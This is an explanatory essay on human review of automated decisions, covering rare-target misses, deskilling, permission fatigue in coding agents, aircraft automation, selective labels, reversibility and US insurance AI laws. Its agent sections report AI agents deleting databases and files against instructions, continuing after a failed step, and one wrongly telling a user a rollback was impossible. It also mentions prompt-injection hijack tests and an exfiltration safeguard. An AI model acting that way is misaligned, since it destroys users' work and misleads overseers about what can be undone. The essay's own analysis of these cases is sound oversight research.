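Reviewers also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even without any alarms. This is called the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people had seen many of the rare targets they missed but had pressed the "nothing there" key too quickly. They asked 20 volunteers to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects. Half of the volunteers could correct their previous answer.

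| Images containing a tool | Missed without corrections | Missed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When volunteers could correct their answers, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. But each group had only ten people, and misses still rose from 4% to 10%, so a larger experiment might have detected a smaller effect. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity explained radiologists' misses, because their volunteers answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists typically take 30 to 90 seconds.

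In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms screened showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during the hospital's screening.

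The laboratory differed from the clinic in more than the base rate. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and had no other patients to deal with. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, but interruptions there could have had the opposite effect.

The radiologists' stricter threshold for reporting cancer explains part of the result. If they had only become stricter, and could still tell the scans apart as well as before, missing 30% of cancers should have cut their false alarms from 27% to about 10%, but the rate was 20%. This suggests that they also searched less thoroughly in the clinic, although with 50 healthy scans the gap between 10% and 20% is only five scans. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes how people both demand more evidence and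 give up the search sooner when targets are rare.

Some signs of a problem may also be much rarer than the problem itself. In a mobile game about airport screening, players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that any given sign of breast cancer can be ten times rarer than the disease.

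The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer, helped people find more of the rare targets, but they also increased false alarms. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that newly trained airport screeners were also better at finding banned objects when these were common, and that the improvement lasted when the objects became rare again.

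### When software takes the easy cases

Clear-only software has the same effect as those bursts, but the effect lasts, because the software removes mostly healthy scans and raises the base rate among the rest. In the earlier screening example, the base rate rises from 0.6% to about 5%, but the software also clears six of the 60 people with cancer.

A radiologist who read all 10,000 scans and missed 30% of the cancers, the miss rate in Evans and colleagues' clinic, would find 42. After the software clears its share of the scans, 54 cancers remain in the rest, so the radiologist must miss no more than 22% of them for the programme to find as many as before. An improvement from 30% to 22% is plausible. Among Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers who could not correct their answers, misses fell from 31% to 19% when the share of images with a tool rose from 2% to 10%. Unlike the radiologist's scans,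 though, the volunteers' images did not get harder as tools became more common.

The healthy scans left in the queue are the ones the software flagged as suspicious, and they will often look suspicious to a radiologist too. The radiologist also sees fewer ordinary scans for comparison. After a year of odd-looking scans, the radiologist might start to see harmless oddities as normal, or judge slightly unusual scans to be worse than they are, so it is hard to predict which mistakes would increase.

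Hard cases also take longer. Suppose that an insurer's clinicians spend two minutes on each of the 7,000 requests the AI could approve and ten minutes on each of the other 3,000. The average is 4.4 minutes. Automating the 7,000 removes 70% of the requests but only 32% of the work. A manager who cuts the staff by 70%, or keeps the old target of 4.4 minutes per request, leaves clinicians less than half the time the hard requests need. Some of the fatigue that people blame on automation may come from staffing and targets set this way.

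### Loss of skill

Reviewers who rely on software may also get worse at working without it. In late 2021, four Polish clinics started using AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

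The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

Workload could be responsible, according to Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The clinics performed 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI and 1,382 in the three months after, including those that used AI. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested their habits might have changed instead. A bad habit is as harmful as a lost skill to a patient examined without AI, but a clinic could probably correct it faster.

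van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". Doctors who can count on AI to spot growths may give more attention to examining the whole bowel wall. This becomes unsafe, they argue, if a hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the AI fails, and they recommend regular practice with the AI off. In a reply, Budzyń and two co-authors said that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

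*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary, describes a longer study in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. The doctors' performance without AI did not decline, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study took place at a single centre, and the team included developers of the AI. Together, the two studies leave the danger plausible but unproven.

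One-directional authority reduces clinicians' practice in a different way from these clinics, where doctors still examined every patient. Clinicians who review the requests that approve-only software doesn't approve no longer see straightforward ones at all. If the insurer discovers a fault and moves from the middle threshold to the tighter one, the clinicians suddenly receive 2,000 more requests of a kind they may not have judged for years.

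### Permission requests from software agents

A software agent that asks permission only before steps that can't be undone can make dozens of requests in an afternoon. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

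A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are inattentive. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a programmer who reads every request and stops only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, almost the same as the 100% approved by a programmer who never reads them.

Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. This shows they read some of what they are asked to approve. But a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else, so the figure doesn't mean they should reject more individual actions.

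A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about system commands. These users have decided, rightly or wrongly, that permission requests are not worth the interruption.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (14%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so these two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

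The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, but they did not know what the test was about. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it was using the results to justify a change to its product. Even so, 14% is very low for commands that were meant to be obvious.

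The change was to have another AI check the actions. This check, called auto mode, blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, and Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, or about 5%. Adding them as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. As with the Serengeti photographs, people did worst on the cases that the software got wrong.

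Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Users may read a rare, important request more carefully than the fiftieth routine one. But fewer requests may not be enough, because about 83% of the testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

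## When the permitted action is not safe or cannot be undone

A one-directional system takes its permitted actions without asking, so nobody has a chance to refuse them, and the system is only as safe as those actions. Some actions are safe only in certain situations. A car's automatic emergency brake can prevent a collision with whatever is in front, but if it reacts to an obstacle that isn't there, a lorry close behind may hit the car.

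### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep angles they pushed the nose up. If an aircraft's nose points too far above its direction of travel, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), control software that didn't use machine learning. It lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

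The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the original version of MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It acted when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and either of two sensors showed too steep an angle. It could start only a nose-down movement. Once the reading fell, it moved the stabilizer back to its original position, but no further. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

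Lowering the nose is the right response to an approaching stall, but in an aircraft that is climbing normally after take-off, it points the aircraft at the ground.

In October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft took off from Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The crew raised it again, and about five seconds later MCAS lowered it again. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, but only partly countered the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

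A different crew had dealt with the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several activations, the captain noticed that the aircraft kept lowering its own nose and turned off the stabilizer's electric motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

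In March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one. After MCAS had lowered the nose twice, the crew apparently turned off the motor that moves the stabilizer. But the stabilizer was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. Judging by the flight data, the motor was on again about half a minute before the crash. The pilots briefly raised the nose twice, but MCAS lowered it five seconds later and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

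Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and covers unlikely failures that reduce control or add to the crew's workload. In choosing this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have but did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots never faced the shaking column and conflicting instruments at the same time. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses.

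Investigators disagreed about the crews' part in the accidents. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), Ethiopian investigators blamed only Boeing in their final report, which French and American investigators sharply criticised. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in their report on the Lion Air crash (Cranfield University, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

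Whatever their share of the blame, the crews had formal control throughout, because they could reverse every movement and turn off the motor. But an action isn't safe for software to take alone if it is harmless only when a human promptly corrects it.

Boeing's redesign limited when MCAS could take its permitted action. In a statement on the Lion Air investigation, Boeing said that MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to a wrong reading. It also said that pilots would always be able to overcome MCAS by pulling on the control column. A US aviation official told Congress that MCAS could not operate if the sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more (Shepardson, 2019).

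### Ground collision avoidance in fighter jets

Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns, or become disoriented and fly an undamaged jet into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when a crash is imminent and pulls the jet up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to such crashes and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them.

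The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. These figures come from the manufacturer and don't include unnecessary pull-ups. But two of the pilots had passed out over Nevada, about six months apart, and Popular Science reports that both would almost certainly have died without the system.

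Like MCAS, Auto GCAS moves the aircraft in one direction without the pilot's approval, but it acts on better evidence. The original MCAS relied on a single sensor reading, while Auto GCAS compares the jet's predicted path with stored terrain data. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. A pilot who is awake and in control will usually have pulled up before then.

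A mistaken activation of Auto GCAS is also less dangerous than one of MCAS. An unnecessary pull-up gains height and normally gives the pilot more time, whereas each mistaken MCAS activation pushed the aircraft closer to the ground. Once a jet has climbed clear, Auto GCAS does not need to act again, but MCAS kept activating because the faulty reading did not change.

Pilots can intervene with both Auto GCAS and MCAS. Defence Blog notes that Auto GCAS has an override but requires no action from the pilot. The safety of MCAS, however, depended on pilots intervening.

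Even pulling up isn't always safe, because another aircraft may be above. The Air Force has developed a separate system to prevent mid-air collisions, and Air Combat Command describes work to combine the two.

### When a favourable decision harms someone else

The case for approve-only authority depends on wrong refusals doing more harm than wrong approvals. That may not hold once we count the effects on people other than the applicant and the organisation.

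*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses bail, where a released defendant may return for trial or commit another crime. If software could release defendants but not detain them, its decisions would always favour the defendant, but someone released by mistake could injure a stranger. Wrongly jailing someone is also a serious harm, so neither releasing nor detaining is safe in general.

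Child-protection hotlines have a similar problem. Staff decide which calls to investigate. Software that could only dismiss calls would spare families an investigation, but a mistaken dismissal could leave a child in danger. That child would have no application to appeal and might not know that anyone had called.

In other cases the harm falls on the person who received the favourable decision. A woman whose scan the software wrongly clears loses time in which doctors could have treated her cancer. A patient whose insurer approves an unnecessary operation faces the risks of surgery. Benefit fraud mostly costs taxpayers, each of whom loses too little to notice. But if the fraudster used a stolen identity, the victim may have to prove that they owe nothing.

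Under the earlier cost rule, the threshold was 5% when a review cost $50 and a wrong approval cost the insurer $1,000. If each wrong approval also costs other people $9,000, the total is $10,000 and the threshold falls to 0.5%. A request with a 3% chance of failing then has an expected loss of $300, but the insurer bears only $30 of it. An insurer that considers only its own costs will skip the $50 review and approve the request.

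Wrongly awarding a small welfare payment, such as the Scottish Child Payment, costs the state a modest sum and probably does nobody much harm. But wrongly releasing someone on bail may do so much harm that the software could safely release very few people on its own.

### Errors among cleared cases

Wrong approvals can stay hidden because nobody appeals against an approval and no reviewer sees the approved cases. The organisation also lacks the information it needs to train better software.

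Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded truth about a case, such as whether a patient had cancer. Labels are selective when earlier decisions determine which cases get one. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, policing, credit, financial auditing and content moderation.

Hidden mistakes can also be among the unfavourable decisions. A bank learns whether approved applicants repay their loans, but never whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that testing lending software only on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for applicants in general. At child-protection hotlines, the missing information is about families who were not investigated. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that some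 outcomes, such as a child's placement in foster care, are visible only for the calls that staff decide to investigate.

Insurance software that can only approve requests resembles the hotline, because clinicians examine only the requests it refers to them. Cleared scans are in between, since a missed cancer may cause symptoms, perhaps a year or two later.

Suppose an insurer receives 400 requests a year for a new drug, and 100 of them (25%) fail its rules. The AI approves 300, including 60 that fail, and refers the other 100 to clinicians, who find all 40 that fail. The insurer's records therefore show 40 failing requests out of 400, or 10%. The insurer trains a second version on these records, and because they understate how often requests for this drug fail, the new version approves more of them.

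| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the AI approves | 300 | 360 |
| Wrong approvals | 60 | 84 |
| Requests referred to clinicians | 100 | 40 |
| Failing requests the clinicians find | 40 | 16 |
| Failure rate in the insurer's records | 10% | 4% |
| True failure rate | 25% | 25% |

The recorded failure rate falls from 10% to 4%, while wrong approvals rise by 40%. A manager who saw only the records might loosen the threshold further.

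Leaving the cleared cases out of the training data doesn't solve the problem. The clinicians refused 40 of the 100 requests they saw, so the next version would overestimate the failure rate at 40% and might refer many good requests.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a loop of this kind mathematically, for decisions such as loans where outcomes are known only for accepted cases. The outcomes of the cases one model accepts become the data for the next model. The model can also change the cases themselves, for example if fraudsters learn which claims it accepts.

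*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated a hotline where outcomes were known only for calls that staff chose to investigate. Every method that learned from those outcomes performed worse than it did with full information. The drop was especially large for a method named after Madras, one of the researchers who introduced learning to defer.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which researchers can estimate outcomes they don't see. Cases with the same recorded details must be equally likely to fail whether or not anyone observed the outcome. Human decisions often break this condition because a judge may notice something about a defendant that isn't in the file, a problem that software avoids if it uses only the file.

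But every type of case must also have some chance of being observed, and a fixed routing threshold prevents this. Requests that the software scores as safe enough to approve never reach a clinician, so finding out how many of them fail requires checking the cleared cases, and more data from referrals can't replace those checks.

### Recoverable steps that add up to a permanent loss

Rules for software agents usually classify each action separately. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost a folder of files to a series of moves, an action that seems recoverable because anyone can move a file back.

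According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move the files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file instead.

Suppose the files were A, B and C, and the missing folder was called "archive". The agent's first move renamed A to "archive", which Gupta could have reversed. The second renamed B to "archive" and overwrote A, and the third did the same with C and overwrote B. Gupta was left with only the last file, and the agent could not recover the others. A rule that permits moves because they are reversible would have permitted all of these commands. The agent could have avoided the loss by checking that the folder existed. The account comes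 from Gupta's own bug report, but the mechanism he describes is simple.

Harmless steps can also combine to leak information. Reading a private file changes nothing, and neither does opening a web page, but an agent that does both can send out the file's contents in the page request. Waghmare and Sufi tested a safeguard against this. Once an agent has read data, the safeguard requires approval before the agent contacts any website not on an approved list.

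They applied it to recordings of agents in tests, some of which included hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. The safeguard would have stopped all 29 for approval, while a rule requiring approval before every change would have stopped 18. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the safeguard would have requested approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. All 11 additional attacks involved opening web pages, so the result shows the value of treating web access as a possible leak and may not extend to other combinations.

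### Mistakes about what can be undone

An agent can also take a single irreversible action because it misjudges what the action will do. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. In April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found a mismatch in login credentials. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the company's live database and its backups, and the deletion took about nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

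Crane, PocketOS's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. A written rule like this relies on the agent to recognise which commands are destructive.

Whether PocketOS could undo the deletion also depended on how the agent made it. Abdelwahab, who works for the hosting company Railway, explains that customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent sent its request directly to Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. A list of permitted actions that marked volume deletion as recoverable would have been correct only for the website.

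In September 2026, a developer reported a similar misjudgement by Claude Code. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a test environment, which normally puts nothing valuable at risk. The environment contained links to live files, which the agent treated as ordinary folders, deleting their contents. It also damaged the version history the developer needed to undo the deletion. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* traces the story to a Reddit post that is no longer online, so the details are less certain than in the PocketOS case.

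Agents sometimes make the opposite mistake and say that a reversible action cannot be undone. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts how an agent from the company Replit deleted an entrepreneur's database and then told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. Had he believed the agent, he might have given up on it.

### Time, cost and who bears the loss

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible.

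| Class | What recovery requires | May the agent act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Yes |
| Restorable | Restoring a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Yes, but it must notify someone |
| Compensable | A known further step, at a limited and predictable cost | Only within a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | No, it must ask each time |
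| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never |

People find it hard to apply these classes consistently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with AI assistance. Sufi later reviewed a sample, also with AI suggestions, and approved 148 ratings. Only 75 matched the draft, while 67 classed the tool's effects as harder to reverse than the draft had. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

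Their experiments also show that undoing an action can do damage. In one, an agent edited a file, a colleague edited it later, and the researchers restored the saved original, which erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. A more careful method compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file alone for a person to sort out. An action that is easy to reverse immediately may be much harder to reverse a day later, after others have built on it.

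A deletion with a 48-hour delay can be undone only if somebody notices it within 48 hours, and people are least likely to be watching the actions that an agent is allowed to take on its own.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it is technically possible but prohibitively expensive. It assumes that the available tools determine how reversible a task is, and that this is known before the agent starts. But PocketOS's founder did not know that the agent could find a credential with permission to delete the live database.

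Neither definition fully accounts for who bears the loss. Under Waghmare and Sufi's classes, an action is compensable if the person or organisation behind the agent would accept the result, even though other people affected by it may not. Railway eventually restored PocketOS's data from separate disaster backups, and its chief executive said this took 30 minutes once he had spoken to Crane. But the restoration could not recover the business lost on the Saturday before it, when customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent that day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

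An action should therefore count as recoverable only if someone can reverse it before serious harm occurs, at a cost they can afford, and without leaving the loss with people who never agreed to the risk. By this standard, even isolating a suspicious email can be irreversible. If the email contained a deadline for that evening and the security team releases it the next morning, the recipient has already missed the deadline. Approving insurance for an operation may be just as hard to reverse, because the insurer might recover its money but nobody can undo the operation once it has been performed.

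### Measuring reversibility for learning agents

Researchers have also tried to measure how reversible actions are, so that an agent can learn to avoid irreversible ones without being given a list of them. Most of this work is in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test based on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player can push boxes but not pull them. An agent that takes the shortest route to its goal pushes a box into a corner, where it can no longer be moved. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable. The reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, so an agent that only maximizes reward takes the shorter route.

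One remedy is to give the agent an extra reward for staying able to return to the starting state. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) extends this idea by rewarding the agent for staying able to complete many possible later tasks, including a return to the start. An agent that traps the box loses some of this reward because it can no longer do any task that requires the box elsewhere.

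*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how much an action reduces the agent's ability to reach other states. A state that takes n steps to reach has a reachability of γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1, and a state the agent can't reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty is the average fall in reachability across all states, compared with a baseline.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent could originally reach some state in two steps, so its reachability is 0.81. If an action lengthens the route to twelve steps, reachability falls to 0.28, a loss of 0.53. If the action makes the state unreachable, the loss is 0.81. The measure therefore counts delay as well as permanent loss. However, it gives a customer's booking no more weight than any other detail of the world.

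The choice of baseline matters too. If the agent compares the world's current state with its starting state, it has an incentive to prevent irreversible changes that people make, such as eating their lunch. Comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes that incentive.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes another method, in which software learns an "arrow of time" from experience. Irreversible actions tend to leave things more disordered, as when a vase breaks, so the software can learn which changes usually happen in only one direction.

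*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests how irreversibility affects agents that have to learn without a person resetting the task. It uses eight simulated tasks in which robots handle objects, and a setting from 0 to 1 that controls how many irreversible states there are and how severe they are. As irreversibility increased, these agents became permanently stuck and their performance collapsed.

Agents built on language models have received less of this kind of testing. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember past work, calls rollback their rarest capability. Undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion, is rarer still. Two widely used tests, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an agent's actions were correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one. A company that chooses an agent by these scores can't tell from them how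 many of the agent's mistakes would be permanent.

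## Insurance and lending: software that may approve but not refuse

Some insurers voluntarily let software approve but not refuse. American states have been writing versions of this rule into law since 2024, and Medicare is now testing it on the public.

### What the state laws require

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity (whether the patient needs the treatment). Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on the subject later in 2025. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes four more, from Georgia, Iowa, Utah and Washington. Colorado's 2026 legislation follows the same approach.

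| State | Conditions for refusing care as medically unnecessary |
|---|---|
| California | AI may not refuse. A licensed clinician decides after considering the patient's history and circumstances. |
| Maryland | AI may not refuse. |
| Texas | AI may not make the refusal, even in part. |
| Nebraska | AI may not be the sole basis. |
| Iowa | AI may not be the sole basis. A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the refusal. |
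| Washington | The insurer may not rely solely on AI. A licensed clinician refuses after reviewing the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. |
| Arizona | The insurer's medical director reviews each refusal and uses independent medical judgement. |
| Utah | The reviewer uses independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. |
| Georgia | A clinical peer takes part in the review, and AI may not supersede that person's judgement. |
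| Colorado | A clinician approves the refusal. |

A ban on using AI as the sole basis for a refusal is the easiest of these rules to satisfy. Suppose software marks a request "criteria not met" and a nurse confirms the refusal two seconds later. The insurer can argue that the refusal was based on the nurse's decision as well as the software's. In Utah or Arizona, the same confirmation would break the law because the nurse relied entirely on a recommendation. But a regulator would have to prove that reliance, which is hard unless the insurer records which pages reviewers open and for how long.

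Washington's law gives an auditor more to check because it lists what the reviewer must evaluate. Insurers there must also report the percentage of their refusals made with the help of AI, but that figure won't show how often a clinician would have decided differently without AI.

The laws of California, Maryland and Nebraska cover delay as well as refusal. Of the four 2026 laws that the National Law Review compares, only Iowa's covers delay, according to the Review. But the laws that cover delay are aimed at delays that AI causes. If a request waits three weeks because the insurer employs too few clinicians, the software arguably didn't cause the delay.

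Many patients fall outside the state laws. Most workers with insurance through an employer are in plans that the employer funds itself, and KFF explains that federal law exempts these plans from most state insurance rules. A separate federal rule requires Medicare Advantage plans to have a health professional review any refusal based on medical necessity. The Trump administration has also proposed that Congress override many state AI laws, and it isn't clear whether the insurance rules would remain in force.

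### Cigna's batch refusals and UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Cigna's 1.2-second refusals, described earlier, came from a process that already resembled approve-only authority. Software checked whether the test or procedure on each claim was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna paid the claims that matched and sent the others to its doctors, who could refuse them in batches.

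Cigna replied that the software was not AI and only sorted billing codes, and that the process mostly covered inexpensive tests. It also said that nobody lost care, because the patients had already been treated. Those patients could still be billed. Whether the software counts as AI makes little difference to how much control a doctor has over a decision made in about a second.

The dispute over UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* describes a 2023 class action in which patients alleged that the software overrode their doctors' recommendations and denied their claims. They also alleged that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays close to the predicted length. UnitedHealth replied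 that nH Predict is a guide for planning care, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

If the allegation about managers is true, UnitedHealth's staff were in much the same position as the Polish job advisers whose managers discouraged overrides. They could depart from the software's estimate, but at some risk to themselves.

In early 2025, federal judges dismissed some of the claims against each company and allowed others to continue. KFF reported in May 2026 that lawsuits over such algorithms were still pending. In a related case, the US Labor Department accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without assessing each patient's medical need. Their settlement created a fund to compensate people whose claims the company had improperly denied.

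### Medicare's live test

Traditional Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans, had rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) introduced it for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include spinal injections for pain and implanted nerve stimulators. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, assigned each state to a technology company that reviews requests with the help of AI.

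CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to review a request and confirm that it doesn't meet Medicare's criteria before a company may refuse it. The guide doesn't require this review for approvals, so the software may approve requests alone. After a refusal, the patient's doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician with relevant expertise. The doctor can also provide the treatment anyway and appeal when Medicare denies the claim.

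Doctors can treat a patient without asking for approval first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, so the doctor takes on the financial risk.

A request can also fail before anyone considers whether the patient needs the treatment. The guide allows a company to refuse a request that contains technical errors or too little information. A company can also dismiss a request without reviewing medical necessity, for example because the patient's Medicare number is invalid.

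Dismissals are common. In slides for the Ohio State Medical Association (2026), Innovaccer, which handles Ohio, reported that it had logged 45,000 cases since May and dismissed about 22% of them, or roughly 9,900. It was approving about 80% of cases, presumably not counting the dismissals. Some dismissals do no harm, because the treatment was never part of the pilot and the doctor can go ahead, but others require the doctor to start again.

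CMS had some reason to expect that prior authorization would be safe. Federal Register's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) reports that an earlier programme for regular, non-emergency ambulance trips lowered spending without any increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. Those measures would miss much of the harm from delaying a pain injection, because a patient may suffer for weeks without going to hospital.

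### The Texas figures

The best-known numbers from WISeR come from Texas, where Cohere Health reviews requests. Washington Post Intelligence published them in March 2026. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports the numbers as about 62% of requests approved on the first submission, rising to 84% after physician review.

Of every 100 requests, 38 did not get approval at first and 22 of those got it later. If Cohere's clinicians granted those later approvals, they approved 58% of the requests the software referred to them, which would be strong evidence that they were not simply refusing them all.

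But the words "first submission" suggest that some of the 22 were approved on a second one. If so, a clinician at Cohere had already signed the refusal, and the patient's doctor then sent more records or argued the case by phone. Those approvals would show that new evidence can change a decision, but not that the clinician had judged the original file independently.

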